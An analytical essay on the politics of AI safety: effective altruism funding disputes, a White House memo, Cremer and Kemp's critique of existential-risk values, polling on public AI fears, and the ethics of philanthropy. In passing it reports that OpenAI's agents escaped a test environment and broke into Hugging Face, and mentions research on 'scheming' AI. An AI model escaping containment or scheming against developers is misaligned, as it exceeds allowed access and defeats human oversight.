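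The total is plausible, since known grant-makers gave more than half that amount to AI safety in 2025 alone. But most of the 2025 money paid for technical research, security and training. Sacks argued that the funding had changed public opinion, citing polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants that could explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, this suggests they had little success.

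The attacks grew much sharper in September 2026. A memo circulating in the White House that month accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". Its author named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the network. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the author was a Trump political adviser who did not work at the White House. AFP later called it a White House memo.

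Daniela and Dario Amodei have personal ties to the effective altruism movement. Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who was once Dario's housemate. But The Standard's *Effective Altruism* does not credit either Amodei with starting the movement's early organisations, and both have distanced themselves from the movement.

DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how right-wing influencers on X began tracing the money after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed case, alleging that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and exploited a hacking incident to do it. The table lists the main events in the newspaper's account, followed by the administration's response.

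| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduce AI bills |
| 28 July | Employees of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page investigation of the break-in |
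| 8 September | Coxon resigns, writing that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorse it |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax |
| Week of 21 September | The memo circulates in the White House |

The sequence of events is not in dispute. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped inspire effective altruism, gives much the same account in defending the movement, although he puts Amodei's essay three days after Coxon's resignation instead of four (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*).

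The Review shows that many of these people know each other and depend on the same donors. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Christiano. A legislator who heard the same opinion from Encode, METR and Redwood could easily think that the three groups had reached it independently.

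There is also good evidence that someone planned the publicity for Coxon's resignation. According to the Review, The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, shared the post within 15 minutes. But newspapers often hold an interview until its subject makes an announcement, and a person with no followers needs help to be heard. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic (Duncan, 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*), could have arranged all this himself.

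Several of the Review's other links are weak. It connects Hedley to Sam Bankman-Fried because Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million, but that fund closed in 2022 and Hedley joined Longview in 2024. It treats having an account on a public effective altruism forum as evidence of belonging to the movement. It reports that Lieu and Obernolte took donations from Anthropic, but federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a company political committee. It also ties Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress.

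The Review cites no message, payment or witness showing that anyone directed the whole campaign. OpenAI's own accident set everything off, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse it. A central planner would also have needed the cooperation of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who have fought each other in court. Little of the campaign was hidden. The non-profits behind the letter were named as supporters, and Encode discloses its funders.

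The Review's method would implicate the Review too. Peter Thiel co-founded the paper, Sacks once edited it, and the two later worked together at PayPal, but these links don't show that Sacks commissioned the article. Thiel has also funded parts of effective altruism, according to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, so following enough links could place him on both sides.

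Effective altruists reply that they have no leader who could give orders. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, whose Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, adds that the movement has given more money to global health than to AI for many years. The lack of a leader answers the accusation of central command, but a movement can be influential without one. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who wanted Congress to concentrate on present harms, complained in 2023 that effective altruists were better organised and more alike in their views than her own allies. Her allies also briefed legislators. Advocacy coalitions of every kind time their announcements, and people don't usually consider this a conspiracy.

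The critics' best argument is that a small group believes it should decide for everyone else. That worry does not depend on a conspiracy, and it would remain even if every grant and friendship were public. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, compared AI safety advocates to Marxist-Leninists in a post that Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. He argued that both groups claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader that appeared in the Hindustan Times, described the attacks on the movement as too crude but expressed alarm that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

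### Do the warnings help the companies?

An older accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that shut out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, and Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with such a system. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million and whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, was paying experts who supported licensing. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups.

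Who is right depends on how legislators write the rule. If everyone who trains a model needs a licence, a small company with two lawyers suffers more than Google. If the rule covers only the largest developers, as California's SB 53 does, it raises the leaders' costs and exempts most start-ups.

The companies' spending does not fit the theory well. If strict rules protected the leading companies, their executives and investors should fund candidates who support them. Anthropic did, but Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz gave more money to the opposite side. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also opposed licensing in 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

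The radio host Erick Erickson makes a newer version of the accusation. He argues that Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing and spending heavily on chips, and wanted Washington to halt its rivals' progress before free models caught up (Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*). A slowdown might suit every leading company, since each could spend less on computing without falling behind. But it would also delay the products that investors were paying for, and nobody has shown that this calculation lay behind Amodei's essay. The leaked bill is better evidence of self-interest, because it would have made it hard for the government to block a model, including one of Anthropic's. That doesn't mean the company is insincere when it says its product is dangerous.

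### Industry and officials under the same standard

Other groups used these methods before the AI safety field did, and some have spent far more. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That total covers every subject they lobbied on, but it is more than 20 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for Horizon's first fellows. In 2023, two fellows in the offices of Black members of Congress held posts that their sponsoring foundation described as "presented by" Google and Facebook. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers congressional staff six weeks of off-the-record sessions on AI policy "through a market-oriented lens."

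Sacks had a better claim to authority than any donor, because an elected president appointed him and could dismiss him. But he came from the industry whose rules he helped to write. So did Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes as the other main architect of Trump's AI policy. If Cotra's former job at Coefficient Giving is a reason to examine her report closely, Krishnan's is a reason to examine the administration's opposition to AI regulation just as closely.

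The administration also ran a publicity campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), and the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that in late September critics of Amodei prepared a hostile briefing for Trump ahead of the dinner. Officials may argue for their policies and presidents may take private advice, but its author held no White House post and was trying to turn the president against a named company and its chief executive. The people he accused learned the briefing's contents because someone gave Axios a copy.

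## Do the field's values and priorities differ from the public's?

A small group's influence over existential-risk policy would matter less if the group wanted what everyone else wants. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two of the field's research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge, argue that its values differ from the public's. They say the field's founding definitions contain disputed moral views that few people hold, and that these views affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend. They conclude that a narrow group should not make these choices alone.

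### Values inside the definitions

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three moral views. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they think adding a happy person improves the world, just as making an existing person happier does. Transhumanists value using technology to turn people into beings with far longer lives and greater abilities. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should choose what they expect to be best for the distant future, even if another choice would do more for people alive today.

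Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk reflects this outlook. It includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years but made no major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war next year would. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

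In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more neutrally, as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who cares more about equality or virtue than about technology might disagree.

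Broad definitions also make risk estimates easy to misread. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. That figure includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance that humans will go extinct. Cremer and Kemp would make extinction a separate subject, so that scientists could study it without first agreeing on which futures are worth having.

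This first step of the argument is convincing for the philosophical books and papers that Cremer and Kemp examined. They describe the techno-utopian approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual authors fit to different degrees. The step is less convincing for AI policy, because California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, and a legislator can vote for it without any opinion about posthumans.

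### How many people share these values?

The evidence for the second step is thin. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of utilitarians, who are themselves a subset of consequentialists. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

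Neither survey covered the general public. The second describes transhumanists but doesn't show how many other people agree with them, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many do. It is still a fair guess that few people hold all three views, since each seems uncommon on its own.

Psychologists have asked ordinary people how they judge human extinction. Cremer and Kemp report that Schubert, Caviola and Faber found some overlap between lay judgements and the arguments of the field's experts in some contexts, but that the overlap depended heavily on how the survey framed the question. If wording affects people's answers that much, many of them may have no settled view for the field to contradict.

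### When the values change the decision

Imagine that a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and the second would certainly save 100,000 people. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the first programme saves 8,000 lives on average (8 billion divided by a million), so the second is better.

Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate that 10^16 people, or ten million billion, could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. If all those people count equally, the first programme saves 10 billion lives on average, 100,000 times as many as the second. Only the number of people who count differs between the two calculations. Bostrom accepted the implication, writing that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives.

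The choice of values matters much less when a programme would reduce the risk by more. If only living people count, the first programme would do as much good as the second if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. A cut of one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Anyone who believes that AI may well kill everybody within a few years, and that a law could make this noticeably less likely, has enough reason to support the law without considering people not yet born. A critic who opposes that law probably disagrees about how likely these outcomes are.

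The third step of the argument is therefore strongest where the danger is remote or where researchers have to rank dangers. Bostrom called the great disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity recovered from them. Someone who cares mainly about living people would rank a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity much higher than Bostrom does. Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field ranks AI above climate change because it is easier to tell a story in which AI kills everyone, even though the evidence about climate change is far better.

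Values also affect which remedies people choose. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp observed that Ord recommended research into safe advanced AI but did not recommend delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense for someone who thinks a future without advanced technology would be a catastrophe, while someone who doesn't might be happy to stop. The criticism is now dated, since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and *Pacing the Frontier* both called for a slower pace. But people can support a delay and still want the technology eventually, so the disagreement about a permanent halt remains.

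Bostrom has also written that if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, the world might need constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through wearable cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would abuse such emergency measures, and they point out that some people would welcome the idea while others would be appalled.

### Must the field resemble the public?

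In the final step of their argument, Cremer and Kemp appeal to moral uncertainty. They think it reckless to let the followers of one unusual moral theory steer decisions that affect everyone when philosophers have not agreed on a theory. They conclude that the field is an elite, which they define, following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, as a group that has power to make decisions and that random selection would be unlikely to produce.

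The field plainly meets the first half of the definition, but the second half is doubtful because most people in the field give advice and have no power to decide. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars' influence is growing. They mention that a report by the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks and that Boris Johnson cited Ord when he was prime minister. These examples of influence give outsiders a reason to examine the field closely, but they do not show that it governs anybody.

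A view can also be correct even if few people hold it. Volcanologists are not representative of the people who live near volcanoes, but nobody thinks this makes their warnings less accurate. Cremer and Kemp accept this point, saying that representativeness can settle whether it is safe to rely on one philosophy alone, but not whether the field's philosophy is right.

Cremer and Kemp's larger concession is that there is a strong case for followers of many different moral theories to worry about extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, thinks that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the billions of people who would never be born. But Cremer and Kemp doubt that many of these theories support strong longtermism.

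Defenders of the field add that communities can specialise. Someone who cares about future generations will spend more time on extinction than someone who cares most about poverty, and both may do better by working on what matters to them. Longtermists are common among people who study extinction but very rare among those who run schools, hospitals and welfare systems, where other values dominate.

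Specialisation is a good defence of a researcher's choice of subject but a poor defence of worldwide surveillance, which people with no interest in the far future would also have to live under. Defenders reply that a niche research field could never push such a measure through a legislature, where many other groups have a say. Opponents of SB 53 won many amendments to it, which supports this reply, but that safeguard would not apply to advice that officials receive in private.

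Some longtermists reply that ordinary politics is itself undemocratic because it ignores future people, who may greatly outnumber the living. But future people cannot confirm that longtermists speak for them. Cremer and Kemp propose bringing researchers with other values into the field and sending its policy proposals to citizens' assemblies, partly because they expect diverse groups to judge more accurately.

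### Who is in the field, and how it thinks

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people in AI safety come to share their beliefs. They call the field an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four kinds of activity that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

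Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Discussions in the community persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models. In her spare time, she reads safety research on the community's forums. She meets much the same ideas at each stage. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with factual claims, and that outsiders need to understand the culture before they can judge the claims.

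*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues as a warning. It reports that they found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. As a remedy, it suggests requiring researchers to publish enough for outsiders to check their work. However, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine other communities, so their study cannot show whether AI safety researchers are more inward-looking than climate scientists or economists.

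Journalists and some insiders think AI safety researchers are insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who live, work and sometimes sleep with one another in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Many publish on the web forum LessWrong before submitting their work for peer review, if they submit it at all. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, defends publishing this quickly by saying that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic journals and conferences, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

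Friends are likely to go too easy on each other's evidence. One group of scientists has compared studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly works against its developers, with ape-language research from about 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from inside the network.

Firm figures on who works in the field are harder to find. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says women are scarce, especially in technical jobs, and that the crowd at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office was mostly male and nearly all white. Critics often describe the field as a club of highly educated, secular white men, but neither they nor Transformer gives a headcount.

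If women are scarce in the field, their absence may make it less worried about AI than the public is. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to Transformer. A more representative field might care less about space settlement and want AI companies to move more slowly.

Some members of the field share the critics' worry. When an interviewer asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's big mistakes, they mainly complained that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Others had thought insularity wise, because publicity might start a race to build the technology. This concern had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Leicht still opposes building a popular movement because he fears that one built around data centres and child safety would drop extinction from its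 demands, which assumes that the public's priorities differ from the field's.

### What the public fears

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought the pace was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

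This mood predates that month's warnings. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 survey of 1,001 Americans in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. Because Pew asked about daily life, the results are weak evidence of how much people fear catastrophe.

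The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on the question. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), asking which of 20 possible harms worried them. The least common worry was a rogue AI destroying civilisation, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. The most common was job loss, at 64%.

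In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The highest figure for concern about extinction comes from the pollster David Shor, whose results appear in the newsletter thezvi. After Coxon's resignation, 64% of voters in Shor's polling thought it very or somewhat likely that AI *could* pose a threat to humanity's survival.

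Shor's question is the easiest of the three to agree with, because people who think the danger is remote can still say that AI could pose a threat. The ABC question is stricter, since the 33% includes only people who call the risk high. Anthropic's survey measured worry, and people may think something is possible without worrying about it. That survey also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion.

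People can also worry about a problem without voting on it. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. AI seemed far more important to voters in the NBC exit poll in November, but that poll asked about AI by name and included data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. Shor measured AI's importance against 38 other issues.

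A large minority of Americans fear extinction, but most Americans rank it below jobs or hacking. Researchers who work on it full time rank their priorities differently from the public, even if both would support the same law.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The public's main worries are close to those of a rival group of researchers, who study biased software, surveillance, exploited workers and other harms that AI already causes. Many of these researchers accuse the AI safety field of drawing money and attention away from these problems. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the accusations on both sides. The critics say rich and secure people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them too. AI safety researchers answer that fixing biased software while ignoring uncontrollable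 AI is like rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues think that safety researchers and their critics agree more than these caricatures suggest. Both want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. They differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control. Their values also tend to differ. The safety researchers usually want to protect as many people as possible, including future people, while their critics give priority to people who are already badly off.

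The sociologist Alondra Nelson, formerly acting head of the White House science office, and the philosopher Seth Lazar tried to bring the two sides together in a *Science* essay called "AI safety on whose terms?" According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they objected to treating safety as a narrow technical problem and wanted researchers to study AI together with the social systems around it. Under this approach, the safety of hiring software depends partly on whether a rejected applicant can appeal. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting of researchers from both groups, recorded in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

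The charge of distraction could mean three things, and the evidence differs for each. The first is that extinction warnings make the public forget about present harms. The ABC poll gives little support for this. After weeks of headlines about AI killing everyone, Americans were still about twice as likely to see a high risk of job losses as a high risk of extinction, and 54% saw a high risk of greater inequality. However, one poll cannot show what people would have feared without the warnings.

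Whether existential-risk work diverts money from its critics' priorities depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Moskovitz and Tuna might have given more to malaria prevention and nothing to research on algorithmic bias, while the Humanity AI foundations already fund work closer to the critics' priorities. Diversion is most plausible for legislators' time, because it is limited. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in autumn 2026 lasted about two and a half hours, and the senators could have spent that time on surveillance or hiring software.

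### Different expectations of the future

People with the same values can want different policies if they expect different outcomes. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults about the future of AI, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff similar questions. The table combines results from NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

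| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI already plan, run and publish a scientific study like a qualified professional? | About 25% say yes | About 25% say yes |
| Will it be able to do so by 2027? | About 90% say yes | 38% say yes |
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% say yes | 39% say yes |
| How much of your own work could AI do by 2030? | 75% on average | 28% on average (workers) |
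| What will US unemployment be in 2030? | Most say above 12% | Most workers say about 8% or less |
| How fast will the US economy grow in 2030? (median, inferred from other answers) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of the staff. Experience explains part of the difference. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to master at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never used it. But 96% of the staff expected this, so a wide gap remains even between the staff and regular users.

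In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong in each. This suggests that the two groups reason similarly but start from different forecasts. If the staff are right about the pace, the public may come to agree with them as new models appear. The share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had already risen from 39% to 44% in Morning Consult's September survey of 7,613 people.

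Anthropic's staff are not representative of the whole AI safety field. They have better information, but they also have a financial reason for optimism, because their company's value depends on what its models will be able to do. A vote would not settle who is right about 2027. But a government that acts on the insiders' forecast is acting on something most of its citizens do not believe, and it owes them an explanation.

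### What would people give up for safety?

The field and the public broadly agree that humanity should avoid extinction. They probably disagree about which futures are good, since few people would call a peaceful, low-technology world a catastrophe, but legislatures aren't about to vote on space settlement or posthumans. The most important disagreement for policy is about what to sacrifice for safety, and both the public and the field are divided on it.

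Americans have goals for AI that are hard to achieve together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken about a week after Coxon resigned. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely, and most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. These goals could be compatible if an international agreement slowed China too, but an American slowdown alone would make it harder to outpace China.

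Pollsters get clearer answers when they force a choice. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. But the pollsters did not ask how much of a lead over China voters would give up for a given amount of extra safety.

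Slowing AI development appeals to fewer people when it is offered alongside other remedies. When Anthropic's survey asked people to choose the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% picked making companies legally liable for harm, 44% picked putting safety before growth, and 27% picked slowing development. The most popular hope for AI was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% put in their top three. A pause might delay those cures. Transhumanists would object to the delay because it postpones a better kind of life, while cancer patients would object because they could die before a cure arrives.

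Americans also disagree about who should make these choices. In the same survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. Experts were the most trusted group Anthropic asked about, which helps the field's standing with the public, but most respondents did not say they trusted them. In the Fox poll, voters were split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, and 24% Congress.

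## Is it wrong for private donors to set public priorities?

Even if the donors who fund AI safety wanted exactly what the public wants, many political philosophers would object that a few rich people were choosing on everyone's behalf. Their objection has four premises:

1. Citizens should have roughly equal influence over their common affairs.
2. Large gifts turn wealth into influence over those affairs.
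3. Citizens cannot vote a donor out.
4. Tax relief makes the public pay part of the cost of each gift.

The conclusion is that a democracy should not let private donors set public priorities, or should do so only within limits.

The first premise does not require everyone to be equally persuasive. Few people mind that a good writer has more influence than a bad one. The complaint is about influence that comes from money. Lechterman (2022) writes in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, "Being economically fortunate should not necessarily make someone more politically fortunate."

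The third premise is true, but it also applies to newspaper editors and, for non-members, to trade union leaders. Donors have authority only over their own money, so this premise matters little unless the second is also true and gifts determine which problems and remedies a legislature hears about.

### What a $1 million gift costs the public

A married American with an income of $10 million who gives $1 million in cash to a private foundation in 2026, and nothing else that year, faces two new limits on the tax deduction. Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains that donors can now deduct only what they give above 0.5% of their income, so the first $50,000 is not deductible. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) describes the second limit, which cuts the value of each deducted dollar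 from 37 cents to 35 for people in the top tax bracket. The donor saves 35% of $950,000, or $332,500. The same gift would have saved $370,000 in 2025.

Gifts of shares can cost the public more. A donor who gives away shares that cost almost nothing avoids the federal tax of up to 23.8% they would owe on the gain if they sold them. According to ThinkAdvisor's *What income tax deduction may a taxpayer take for making a charitable* (2024), the donor can generally also deduct the full market value of long-held shares given to a private foundation if the shares are publicly traded. The deduction for unlisted shares is limited to what the donor paid for them.

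| $1 million gift to a private foundation | Income tax saved | Capital gains tax avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $332,500 | None | $332,500 |
| Listed shares that cost almost nothing | $332,500 | $238,000 | $570,500 |
| Unlisted shares that cost almost nothing | Almost none | $238,000 | $238,000 |

The figures for shares assume that the donor would otherwise have sold them. If the donor would have kept them until death, the gain would not have been subject to income tax anyway, and the middle total falls back to $332,500. Going public may have moved Anthropic's founders from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. The full-value rule excludes gifts above 10% of a company's stock, but each founder reportedly holds only about 1.4%.

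The tax deduction can cover only part of the very largest gifts. ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024) puts the limit for gifts of shares at 20% of a year's income, with any excess carried forward for up to five more years. A founder with an income of $10 million a year who gave away $100 million in shares could deduct at most $2 million a year for six years. That would save about $4.2 million in tax, or 4% of the gift, on top of any capital gains tax avoided.

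Ordinary donors save less tax than rich donors on each dollar they give. A household in the 12% bracket saves at most 12 cents, and only 9% of all tax returns include itemised deductions, compared with 83% of those reporting $5 million or more. The public therefore adds more to the same gift when the donor is richer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) calls the "upside-down effect".

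Because donations receive tax relief, taxpayers who think AI extinction is a fantasy help pay for research into it. They also help pay for churches and opera houses they never use, and elected legislators wrote the rules that allow this. A donor who claimed no relief would avoid the fourth premise but still face the first two. The subsidy gives the public a good reason to attach conditions to large gifts, but the main objection is to donors' influence.

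### Equality, paternalism and debt

The political theorist Rob Reich, author of *Just Giving* (2018), thinks foundations need a special justification. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, he calls them "institutional oddities" because they have little accountability, receive generous tax subsidies and can be bound forever by a donor's preferences. But he does not want to abolish them. He asks what a foundation could do for democracy that governments and companies do badly, and his answer has become the best-known defence of large-scale giving.

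Lechterman also sees a place for philanthropy. Citizens disagree about which art, sport or religion deserves support, so he would let majorities fund what they like through the state and minorities do so through gifts. Donations also keep campaign groups independent of the government they criticise. He objects when rich donors dominate those groups, and when private money takes over decisions that citizens ought to make together, such as those about poverty relief, basic education and police protection. People need these services to live as free and equal citizens, and a donor who provides them is not answerable to the people who depend on them.

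Protection from extinction seems to belong on that list, since extinction would leave no free and equal citizens. Lechterman would allow private help in an emergency if it were temporary and helped public bodies to take over. By that test, a grant that trains staff for a government safety institute is better than one that builds a permanent private substitute. A review in Law & Liberty criticizes him for giving too little weight to the unforeseen effects of rewriting old traditions of giving, but his test for emergencies would not require rewriting them.

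Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with the relationships that gifts create. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that people should judge philanthropy by its political consequences as well as its benefits. One of those consequences is paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of an essay she wrote with Reich, paternalism means taking lasting authority over people who can decide for themselves, and then judging on their behalf. This can wrong them even if they consent and end up better off, because it insults their judgement and leaves them in a weaker position.

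Private donors have a kind of authority over some grantees in AI safety, such as a researcher who needs the same funder's approval every year and has seen the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdraw support over someone's public statements. The public is less clearly in that position. A law that stops a company from endangering bystanders is not paternalistic towards the company, just as a drink-driving law does not exist mainly for the driver's own good. The charge of paternalism is stronger when people understand a risk and would accept it, for example because they have cancer and want AI to find a cure sooner. A donor who pays to slow the technology down is then overruling, or trying to overrule, their judgement about their own lives.

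Chiara Cordelli's objection is the most radical, because she doubts that the money belongs to the donors. *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* (Cordelli, 2016) begins with John Rawls's idea that people rightfully own what is left once just institutions have collected everyone's fair share. Actual governments, she argues, provide too little education and healthcare. The rich pay lower taxes as a result and can buy good schools and doctors for themselves. Even rich people who gain nothing share liability, as citizens, for what their government does in their name. The rich therefore owe compensation to fellow citizens who go without. "Debtors cannot be choosers," she writes, so donors should set aside the causes they care about and first pay for urgent needs such as primary schooling and maternal care.

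On this view, a billionaire who funds AI safety may be like a man who owes his neighbour $1,000 and gives it to a lifeboat charity instead. Even if the charity is excellent, the money was not his to give. In this version of the argument, the creditors are the billionaire's fellow citizens, so a gift of malaria nets to another country would not repay the debt either.

A defender could answer that the neighbour also needs the lifeboat, and that repaying a debt doesn't help a creditor who has died. That answer works if the danger is large and the grant would noticeably reduce it, so it depends on the disputed forecasts. Cordelli's main aim is for giving to follow principles of justice, not for the public to control it, though she concedes that democratising it may in practice be the only way to achieve this. An elected government that spent the same money on stadiums would still violate those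 principles.

### The case for letting donors choose

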